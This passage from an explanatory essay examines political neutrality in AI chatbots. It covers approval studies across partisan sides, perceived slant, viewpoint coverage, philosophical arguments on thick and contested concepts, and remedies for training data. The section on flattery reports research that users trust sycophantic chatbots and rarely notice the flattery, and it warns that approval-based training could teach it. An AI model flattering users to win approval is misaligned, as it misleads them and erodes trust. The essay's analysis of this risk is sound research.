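| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and the gap between the sides averaged less than 5 percent. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can accept the same answer, though a score of 0.68 means the average rating was slightly below "agree", not that 68 percent of participants approved.

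Participants on each side gave a balanced answer about 8 percent less approval than one that argued their side. The researchers consider this loss small enough that a balanced chatbot could attract partisans. But even an answer arguing the opposite side scored nearly 0.5, only about 0.27 below one arguing the participant's own side, and the balanced answer's loss is more than a fifth of that gap. The loss was also much larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on cutting police budgets.

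Four of the five default answers were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and GPT's had the largest gap. Replacing GPT's default with the balanced answer would raise conservatives' approval by 0.08 and lower liberals' by 0.03. Grok's default had an average gap of only 0.01, the same as the balanced answer's, but this was because it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. It was also less popular overall, and was on the frontier for only one issue.

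Answers to charged prompts got significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones. In one prompt about deportation, someone asked whether immigration agents could arrest a neighbor who had slammed a door while speaking Spanish. Any answer to that would probably please people on both sides less than an answer to "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?" The participants were also judging an answer to somebody else's question, so the results don't show how the person who asked would have reacted.

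The study is better at comparing kinds of answer than at judging individual answers. About 19 people rated each answer, nine or ten per side, which is too few to identify the most neutral answer to a given prompt, so the researchers pooled the ratings for each kind of answer across an issue's ten prompts. The study used only GPT to write balanced answers, so it doesn't show whether Claude or Gemini would have written better ones. GPT also had an advantage in writing them because its instructions included both sides' arguments, while the models that wrote the default answers weren't told which disagreement would be used to divide the participants.

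### When one side grades more harshly

Equal approval is a fair test only if both sides use the rating scale in the same way. Suppose opponents of the $15 minimum wage distrust AI and rate all four answers in the earlier example 0.15 lower. B now scores 0.66 from supporters and 0.47 from opponents, a gap of 0.19, while D scores 0.45 and 0.61, a gap of 0.16. D therefore counts as the neutral answer, even though it argues only the opponents' case.

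The developer could instead choose the answer whose lower score is highest, and B would win again. Stray and colleagues tried that rule and another based on the ratio of the two scores, and the balanced answer won on 60 percent of issues under all three. But with enough slightly different answers, all three rules lead to the one that both sides score equally, and that answer shifts toward whichever side gives lower ratings. A side could exploit this by disapproving of everything except its own arguments.

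This doesn't seem to have distorted the overall results, since both sides gave their own arguments almost the same average rating, and their opponents' arguments almost the same too. It may matter on abortion, where conservatives marked the balanced answer down heavily. A developer could correct for it by measuring each side's approval relative to how it usually rates answers, though that would also cancel out some justified complaints.

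### What participants complained about

Participants also explained what they liked or disliked. The researchers used GPT models to help list common reasons and to label each comment with those that applied. Four percent of ratings of balanced answers were very negative, compared with 7 percent for default answers and 14 percent for one-sided ones.

Among people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45 percent complained that it was one-sided or unbalanced, although it gave each side a paragraph of the same length. That looks like the hostile media effect, but it could also mean that GPT had chosen weak arguments for their side. Another 10 percent objected to false balance. One opponent of school vouchers wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." These percentages are rough because they rest on only about 150 comments, labeled by a model that hadn't seen the answers.

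In favorable comments, people mentioned the evidence in balanced answers only 3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for default answers. They were also less likely to praise the clarity of balanced answers. GPT had 150 words to cover both sides, which left little room for studies or examples.

### Asking which party an answer favors

Andrew Hall's study of perceived slant asked a more direct question. In 2025, Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had 24 models answer questions on 30 political topics, then showed Americans pairs of answers and asked about their partisan slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

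*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats saw less of a slant than Republicans but generally agreed on its direction. In one example, an Alibaba model generated an argument for abolishing the death penalty because it allows no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model told to be neutral generated strong arguments for both sides.

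The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is the best part of this evidence, because Democrats had no obvious reason to invent a slant in their own favor. But asking about parties works less well for issues that don't divide people by party. Most participants in the approval study took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative divide. A Democrat who supports the death penalty could find an answer neutral between the parties and still think it unfair.

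The two studies also differ on Grok. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that participants in a later run in 2025 rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. In the approval study, it was the only one without a liberal lean overall. xAI may have changed the model between the studies, or the two questions may measure different things.

### Counting the views in an answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many of the reasonable views on a question an answer includes. They named their measure after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people consider acceptable in public debate:

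coverage = number of views represented in the answer / number of views in the window

In one study, 1,208 Americans wrote down their views on some of 60 questions, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their views. A program grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one view. An answer covered a view if the group's average rating of that answer was at least 4 out of 5.

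On gun control, the researchers found six views. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5 percent held a mixed position. An answer that reflected only these two views would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighted by the number of people who hold each view, it would score 0.66. The eight models' average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41, and all their answers together covered only 69 percent of the views.

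A high score doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold. If an answer includes all six views on guns and four that the model made up, its coverage is perfect but its validity is 0.6. The set of views also depends on who proposed them and who judged them reasonable.

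The models that participants in the slant study considered more neutral tended to have lower coverage (a correlation of −0.41). OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, was among the most slanted models but had the best coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a potential tradeoff between neutrality and including many views. This is plausible, but they compared only seven models, and with so few, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about a third of the time.

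### Three tests, three winners

The gun control question in the coverage study was the same one that Stray and colleagues used to divide their participants. Suppose a developer has three answers to it and runs all three tests, with these invented results:

| Answer | Party it seems to favor | Approval: gun control side, gun rights side | Views covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for careful consideration of a complex issue | Neither | 0.52, 0.52 | 0 of 6 |
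| Gives the main argument on each side | Democrats, slightly | 0.68, 0.67 | 3 of 6 |
| Explains all six views at length | Democrats | 0.60, 0.57 | 6 of 6 |

The first answer scores best on slant because it contains almost nothing that could favor a party. The second scores best on approval and the third on coverage. But many participants will find the third too long, and they may think it favors Democrats if most of its six views allow some regulation.

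Approval is the best of the three tests for a short default answer to a question about values, because it penalizes both empty answers and hard-to-read ones. Coverage would suit an answer for a student who wants to know what people think about guns. The slant test is still useful for checking whether a model's answers consistently lean toward one party.

### Flattery and vagueness

People tend to approve of those who agree with them, so a model trained on approval might learn to flatter. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which users trusted flattering chatbots more than other chatbots. Users may also not notice the flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants called the AI objective or unbiased in their comments about as often when it flattered them (7 percent) as when it did not (8 percent).

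In the approval study, too, when participants rated the statement "This AI response is fair", they scored an answer that argued only their own side slightly higher than the balanced one. One side's opinion of fairness is therefore nearly useless as a test of neutrality. Maximum equal approval handles this fairly well because the same text has to satisfy the other side too. That protection disappears if a chatbot guesses a user's politics and gives each side a different answer, so a developer would have to have both sides rate the same text.

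Hall draws a more optimistic conclusion from the slant study, in which Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. But people may also call an answer unslanted because they like it. In the approval study, where the researchers decided in advance which answers were one-sided, participants preferred the ones that took their side.

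Vagueness is harder to rule out. According to Harrison, answers people perceived as neutral were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". A completely empty answer would probably lose to a balanced one, as C lost to B, but two pleasant paragraphs with few specific claims might do well. To test this, researchers could remove the specific claims from half the balanced answers, keep the length the same, and see whether approval falls.

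### Approval is not truth

Stray and colleagues studied only disputes about values. For example, they asked whether people favor a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. They acknowledge that approval and truth are different, but argue that most real controversies involve values and that even disputes about facts are often about which sources to trust. They also expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers toward accuracy, but they describe this as a hypothesis for future work.

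Opponents are good at finding each other's mistakes but less helpful with mistakes that both sides make. If most people on both sides of the police budget debate wrongly believe that crime went up last year, an answer that corrects them could lose approval from both sides. Forum AI's experts would be more likely to catch the error.

Prompts can also depend on facts even when factual issues are left out. The person who asked about the neighbor needs to know that speaking Spanish is not against the law, and one paragraph for mass deportation and one against it wouldn't provide that. A developer could check the facts first and use approval only to choose among accurate answers.

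Stray would sometimes go further in including mistaken views. If a user believes the earth is flat, Stray thinks the chatbot should include the best arguments for a flat earth, because leaving them out would be disrespectful and the arguments for a round earth should be more convincing anyway. This may work for the shape of the earth, where the evidence is easy to explain, but it's riskier for a false claim about a vaccine, where a user might act on the weaker argument.

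### Who counts as a side

The researchers chose the issues, the survey questions and the two sides. On gun control, participants had to choose between stricter measures and protecting "broad Second Amendment rights", although some people want both. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had found six groups on the same question. A balanced answer can satisfy the average member of each of two large sides while missing several of those groups.

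Stray and colleagues suggest determining the sides from data in future, using proportionally representative clustering. This method divides a population into a chosen number of positions, k, and guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. Stray thinks testing may be practical for only three to five groups. With five, a view needs 20 percent support to be guaranteed representation, while the mixed position on guns, at 5 percent, would need 20 groups.

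Once a minority counts as a side, it has a lot of influence. If 80 percent of people favor a policy and 20 percent oppose it, equal approval gives each opponent four times the weight of each supporter. The researchers present this as an advantage, since smaller groups often have less power. But the decision about who counts also becomes very important, because a group just below the threshold may get nothing. Stray warns that someone could exploit this by making a fringe view look popular in a model's training data.

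Another objection is that treating unequal groups equally can preserve the inequality between them. The researchers reply that favoring the weaker side would drive the other side away from a shared source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. That argument is reasonable for a widely used chatbot's default answers but less convincing for, say, a tenants' advice service. The researchers agree that not every AI system should be neutral.

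### From ratings to a reward

A developer who wants to train a model this way can't survey thousands of people about every answer. Stray proposes training a second model to predict each side's approval, much as a reward model predicts reviewers' preferences. One simple version would be

reward = the lower of the two sides' predicted approval

An answer could then earn a higher reward only by gaining approval on the side that liked it less.

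It is difficult to predict what people on opposing sides will approve of. Hall told Harrison in 2025 that AI couldn't yet predict users' perceptions accurately, and Feroz and Kunst's simulated conservatives liked word swaps that real conservatives didn't care about. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report better results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.88 between the human ranking of models and the ranking that used its predictions. But they replaced only one model's human ratings at a time, so most of each ranking still came from people. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first.

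Newer models may predict people's ratings better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and researchers have already used reinforcement learning to train models to include more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tests such models on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions, with an automated judge. The original judge estimated whether a user would feel that the whole answer represented their view. The researchers changed the judge's instructions because some of the new models were meant to present many views, and they treat the result as an adjusted test, not a direct replacement for the original.

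## Whether a neutral version can exist

A developer can find out which answer the two sides accept most equally, but a critic can still deny that any answer is neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, and philosophers have debated the question for much longer. The case for impossibility rests on three claims: many words evaluate as well as describe, people dispute the meaning of some concepts, and every baseline or middle point is itself a position.

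### Words that describe and judge

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates something. "Selfish" is thick because it conveys that someone put themselves ahead of others and that this was bad. "Bad" is thin because it evaluates an act without describing much about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to a 1985 book by Bernard Williams.

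An editor can often replace a thick word with a description:

- "The guards treated the prisoners cruelly."
- "The guards kept the prisoners awake for three nights."

Someone who thinks the guards were right could accept the second sentence, which is also more informative. But "cruelly" suggests that the guards enjoyed the suffering or didn't care about it. If a guard's diary proves this, leaving that attitude out favors the guards, and the editor should quote the diary.

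The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that a plain description can contain a judgment. On her view, anyone who accepts that a remark "causes offense by indicating lack of respect" must also accept that it is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. A common reply is that people can agree that a dance was an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it, so the description doesn't commit them to condemning it as lewd. Foot's defenders can answer that the dance may be lewd even if people refuse to call it that, just as a dried plum is a prune even if they refuse to call it one. Philosophers also disagree about whether the judgment is part of the meaning of words like "rude" and "lewd" or just something people usually convey by using them.

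An editor doesn't have to settle this. Readers who disagree about sexual morality can all accept "an overtly sexual dance", but some can't accept "a lewd dance". The argument from thick concepts therefore shows only that some words aren't neutral, not that none are. The encyclopedia's examples of purely descriptive terms include "square" and "unequal in income". A writer still has to decide whether to mention that a country is unequal in income, but that is a choice about which facts to include rather than which words to use.

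### Concepts that people dispute

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that people will always disagree about the proper use of concepts such as art, democracy and social justice, and that they can have good arguments for their different uses. People use these concepts to credit somebody with a complex achievement, and they can reasonably disagree about which part of it matters most. New circumstances can also unpredictably change what counts as an achievement.

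Gallie imagined a bowling championship with no points and no judges. One team specializes in speed and another in direction, and each team's supporters call it the champions because they believe it plays the game best. Both teams are trying to live up to the same earlier model of how to play, so their supporters aren't just using the word "champions" for two different things.

Gallie lists three features of democracy that people rank differently: the power to choose and remove governments, equal access to political office, and continuous participation in politics. If a country keeps its elections but abolishes referendums, people with different rankings may disagree about how democratic it still is.

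- "The new law makes the country less democratic."
- "Citizens will still elect parliament but will no longer vote on individual laws."

The first sentence is true if participation matters most to democracy, and doubtful if democracy mainly means being able to remove the government. The second reports the features and lets readers apply their own idea of democracy, which often avoids the dispute.

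A neutral answer is harder to give when a user asks whether a country is a democracy. In the state-media experiment described earlier, a model went from calling China autocratic to calling it democratic. Gallie did not consider Western-style elections a requirement for democracy, and many readers would reject that view. But a good answer can specify which meaning of democracy it is using, and it should include the fact that Chinese citizens can't vote the Communist Party out of power, which is true under any definition.

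### Middle points and baselines

Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, uses arithmetic to argue that a state can almost never find a neutral middle. Suppose person A wants −4 units of something and person B wants 6. The state can provide 1, which is 5 away from each. Then person C arrives, who wants exactly 1, and the same policy now gives C everything. Moving the amount doesn't help, because a number x is equally far from two different numbers a and b only if

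x = (a + b) / 2

The amount equally far from A and B is 1, and the amount equally far from A and C is −1.5, so no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could approximate neutrality by choosing an amount nobody wants, such as 1,000. The three distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are nearly equal in proportion to their size. But they differ by up to 10, while at 1 the distances differ by no more than 5.

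The argument is stronger against a government, which has to set one amount, than against a writer.

- "A carbon tax of $50 a ton would be a reasonable compromise."
- "The three parties propose carbon taxes of $0, $50 and $100 a ton."

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by several of the Fisher paper's researchers, points out that moderate opinions are political positions too. That is a fair objection to the first sentence. The second sentence reports the moderate position without adopting it, though the writer still has to decide whether to include a fourth party that wants $300.

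Whether an act is neutral also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, discussed this problem in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which Iwasa quotes at length. In one of Raz's examples, borrowed from Alan Montefiore, two children ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the stronger child wins. Raz argues that the father may be neutral and still be unfair. In another example, Uruguay has no ties with Somalia or Ethiopia when they go to war, but it could sell both countries a useful commodity that only one of them lacks. Selling nothing is neutral compared with what Uruguay did before the war, but it hurts the country with the shortage compared with what Uruguay could do.

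Writers face the same problem whenever they report a change:

- "The government raised health spending by 2 percent."
- "The government cut health spending by 2 percent after inflation."

Both are true if spending rose from $100 billion to $102 billion while prices rose by 4 percent. A third writer could compare the total with a promised $105 billion and report a $3 billion shortfall. "Health spending rose by 2 percent, less than the 4 percent inflation rate" is better than either original sentence. Someone could still ask for the figure per patient, so no sentence includes every baseline, but an editor can include the ones people are arguing about.

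### Aim, justification and effect

Political philosophers have mostly asked whether a state can be neutral between different ideas of a good life. In the 2012 article *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes several things this could mean. A state violates neutrality of aim if it tries to make one idea of a good life more successful. It violates neutrality of justification if its basic reason for a policy is that one such idea is better or worse than others. It violates neutrality of effect if the policy helps one idea more than its rivals, compared with some baseline, and the state does nothing to offset this. Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to accommodate rival ideas equally, even if some then do better.

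These definitions can be adapted to texts. This table applies them to "people living in the country illegally", the wording the Associated Press (AP) adopted in 2013.

| Neutrality of | A text fails if | The AP's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The writer wants it to help one side | Passes, if the AP was honest about its motives |
| Justification | The reason for the wording assumes that one side is right | Passes, since people on both sides can agree that "illegal" should describe actions |
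| Effect | It helps one side | Probably fails, since support for restrictive policies fell where local media dropped the old phrase |
| Treatment | The writer is stricter with one side's terms | Passes, since the AP also rejected "undocumented" |

Other texts fail on aim but pass on treatment. Suppose a campaigner for a lower voting age writes a carefully balanced summary of the debate because she is sure that readers who see both sides will agree with her.

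A neutral justification can also support an aim that isn't neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of a state that promotes one religion to preserve civil peace. Similarly, an editor might change "cult" to "religious group" after attacks on the group's members. Almost everyone accepts preventing violence as a reason, but the editor is still trying to improve readers' opinion of the group.

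Neutrality of effect is too strict as a general standard for texts. Patten objects that almost no state policy would meet it, and the same is true of news reports. For example, an accurate report that a candidate has been convicted of fraud will lose that candidate votes. Neutrality of aim is impractical because a developer who downloads a million sentences can't find out what each writer wanted. Neutrality of treatment is the most practical of the four standards because anyone can check whether a text attributes both sides' claims in the same way.

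Another, more general objection is that neutrality itself depends on values. Fisher and colleagues mention tolerance and civility, and Iwasa argues that no justification for neutral politics can itself be neutral. This is correct but less damaging than it sounds, because a party can be neutral for partial reasons. In Patten's example, the United States stays neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. An AI company might likewise want balanced answers to keep customers in both parties, and that motive wouldn't make the answers lopsided.

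The values behind neutrality limit how far it should go. Patten bases it on people's fair opportunity to live by their own idea of a good life, so a state owes no neutrality to an idea that denies others this opportunity. OpenAI's exception for slavery is consistent with that reasoning. Waldron (1998) suggests in *Neutrality, Political* that liberals should perhaps admit their neutrality is superficial compared with their own commitments.

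### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues also give more practical reasons for thinking neutrality is impossible. Nobody can be certain of a writer's intent or foresee all of a text's effects. People with biases choose the training data and rate the answers. A model that is neutral on average can still give some biased answers. These are good reasons to expect bias, but they don't prove that a neutral answer can't exist, because an answer could be neutral even if nobody could prove it was.

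The researchers still propose that developers aim for approximations, quoting Raz's remark that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". Iwasa interprets Raz as arguing in the same book that a state can't even approximate neutrality. Both readings may be partly right. Once people agree on a baseline, they can compare how far two texts depart from it, but they can't use that comparison to choose the baseline.

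Fisher and colleagues offer eight techniques. Four apply to a single answer, three to a model as a whole, and one to all the models in use. The table applies them to the question "Should 16-year-olds be allowed to vote?"

| Level | Technique | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | No answer | Unhelpful, and biased if the model refuses one side more often |
| Answer | Avoidance | A related fact, such as the current voting age | May seem to endorse the current rule |
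| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | One view, labeled as biased | The answer can still sway the user |
| Model | Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | No personalization, and the shared answer may be biased |
| Model | Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's politics | Reinforces what the user already thinks |
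| Model | System transparency | A description of the model's general leanings | Knowing about a bias doesn't stop it from influencing people |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | Users may be confused, or choose a model that spreads falsehoods |

A developer can't use all eight at once, since uniform and reflective neutrality conflict. Reflective neutrality is also a very loose use of the word "neutrality". A chatbot that tells both supporters and opponents of a lower voting age that they are right is neutral only in that it flatters both equally.

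Output transparency is more honest, but it is easy to misuse. If a developer attaches "this answer may be biased" to everything, users learn nothing about any particular answer. A specific label, such as "this answer argues for lowering the voting age", would be more useful.

### Imperfect targets are not equally good

A developer who accepts that no text is perfectly neutral might conclude that any training target is as good as another. That doesn't follow, as this pair shows:

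- "The senator's reckless scheme will rob pensioners."
- "The senator's plan would reduce some pensions. Opponents call it reckless."

The second version quotes only opponents, so it isn't perfectly neutral. But it removes the insults from the writer's voice and attributes the opinion to the people who hold it, and it is hard to think of a standard of neutrality by which it is worse than the first. Adding the senator's reason for the plan would improve it further. A developer can rank these three versions without a perfect one for comparison.

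The ranking won't always be complete, because which wording is better can depend on the standard. "Undocumented immigrants" avoids calling anyone illegal, while "people living in the country illegally" is clearer about the law, so somebody has to choose between them. Both are better than "illegals", and having to choose between them doesn't justify training on that word.

Gallie makes a similar argument about contested concepts. He denies that any general principle can determine the best use of such a concept, but holds that some uses, and some changes of mind, are more rational than others. In his example of a sports championship, a team's impressive game wins over a wavering supporter of another team. More committed supporters stay loyal to their own teams but can see why the game was impressive. Similarly, an editor who prefers "undocumented" can admit that the AP's objection to the word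 has some force and still have reasons to keep using it.

Some of the "safe versions" discussed earlier fail even this modest comparison because they replace the writer's claim with a different one. A milder sentence that kept the claim would have been a better target, whatever the right standard of neutrality is.

### Disputes of fact

Balance is a reasonable goal when people disagree about values, but it can produce false statements when they disagree about facts. Suppose a factory reports that it released no chemicals into a river, a campaign group says it released 100 tons, and the inspectors' meters recorded 90. A writer who splits the difference between the factory and the group will report 50 tons, which is 40 tons too low. If residents then disagree about how much to spend on cleaning the river, a budget halfway between two proposals may be sensible.

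False balance usually comes from wording, not arithmetic:

- "The factory and campaigners disagree about whether chemicals entered the river."
- "Inspectors measured 90 tons of chemicals in the river. The factory denies releasing any."

Both sentences are accurate, but the first leaves readers thinking the question is open. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism" and list it among the drawbacks of presenting every view. They also warn that the quality of information may differ between political sides, so a model that draws equally on both may have to include misinformation.

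In their own test, the researchers turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they wanted models to answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 69 percent of them, while GPT-4o answered 65 percent directly. Both models are now old, and GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own. The researchers chose the desired response to each kind of question, and they describe that choice as subjective. Questions about rights are partly about values, so the result does not show that Claude was wrong to hedge.

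The encyclopedia's entry on perfectionism describes a principle that requires the state to be neutral only between ideals that reason can't rank as better or worse. A developer could likewise require balance only where evidence and argument don't favor one view. This would rule out 50 tons as an answer about the river but allow several answers about the cleanup budget. People will sometimes disagree about whether the evidence is good enough, but they can at least argue about the meters instead of counting how many people hold each view.

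Many sentences combine the two kinds of dispute. "The factory was negligent" depends both on what its managers did and on how careful they should have been. An editor can separate these by writing that the managers skipped three of the four inspections the law required. A model trained on the editor's version learns to report the skipped inspections, and readers can decide how serious they were.

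### What a developer can do

One remedy is to keep several reference texts for the same input. Gallie's argument supports this, since he thought that rival uses of a concept have lasting value as criticism of one's own. Keeping several references might also have helped in the study of Wikipedia corrections, where some of the good edits that counted as errors could have matched a second or third reference.

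Extra references cost money, however, since writing a sentence takes longer than labeling one. They also don't fix the weakness of word-matching scores. If a developer accepts "undocumented immigrants", "illegal immigrants" and the AP's phrase as references for the sentence about the mayor, all three get a full score, but the original with "illegals" still scores nearly as well. Several references from writers who think alike would add little, so the developer should look for writers who disagree.

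Another remedy, the perspectivist approach, keeps the annotators' disagreements in the data instead of reducing them to a gold label. It has the best experimental support of the remedies, from Singh and colleagues' work on classifiers and Skobelev and colleagues' work on survey answers. But neither study tested neutral rewrites, where annotators write whole sentences and may never produce the same one twice.

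The approach requires many annotators for every item, and the spread of answers depends on whom the developer recruits. It also preserves mistakes. If three annotators out of ten wrongly believe that the factory released nothing, a model trained on all ten answers should give that answer 30 percent of the time. The approach is therefore better suited to disputed terms than to disputed facts. Even for terms, each user sees only one wording at a time, so a model that matches the spread overall can still give a user a term they consider biased.

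Developers could also record who wrote each target text and by what rule. This is easy to do while building the dataset and difficult afterward, as the uncertainty about who wrote the training rewrites for UnBias-Plus shows. Wessel and colleagues found that ratings of bias shift with the definition, so anyone who reuses such labels needs to know which definition the annotators had.

Fisher and colleagues propose something similar for finished models, a "political nutrition label". It would describe a model's leanings on economic and social questions, the sources of its training data and the makeup of the teams that rated it, with separate labels for different countries. They provide a mock-up but don't test whether anyone would use it. They also cite research in which models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew the models were biased. Such a record probably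 helps developers choosing a dataset more than it helps users reading an answer.

The simplest remedy is to name the standard a text follows instead of calling the text neutral. Labeling one dataset "matches Wikipedia editors' corrections" and another "preferred by American readers" shows developers a difference that labeling both "neutral" would hide. Critics can also check a text more easily against a named standard. The drawback is mainly commercial, since "neutral" is a more attractive label than "follows the AP Stylebook". Naming a bad standard doesn't improve it, so developers still have to defend their choice.

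Developers can combine these remedies, though one reference and a named rule would be enough for most sentences. For the sentence about the mayor, a developer could keep all three immigration terms, record which newsroom or group of annotators chose each one and when, and leave "illegals" out.
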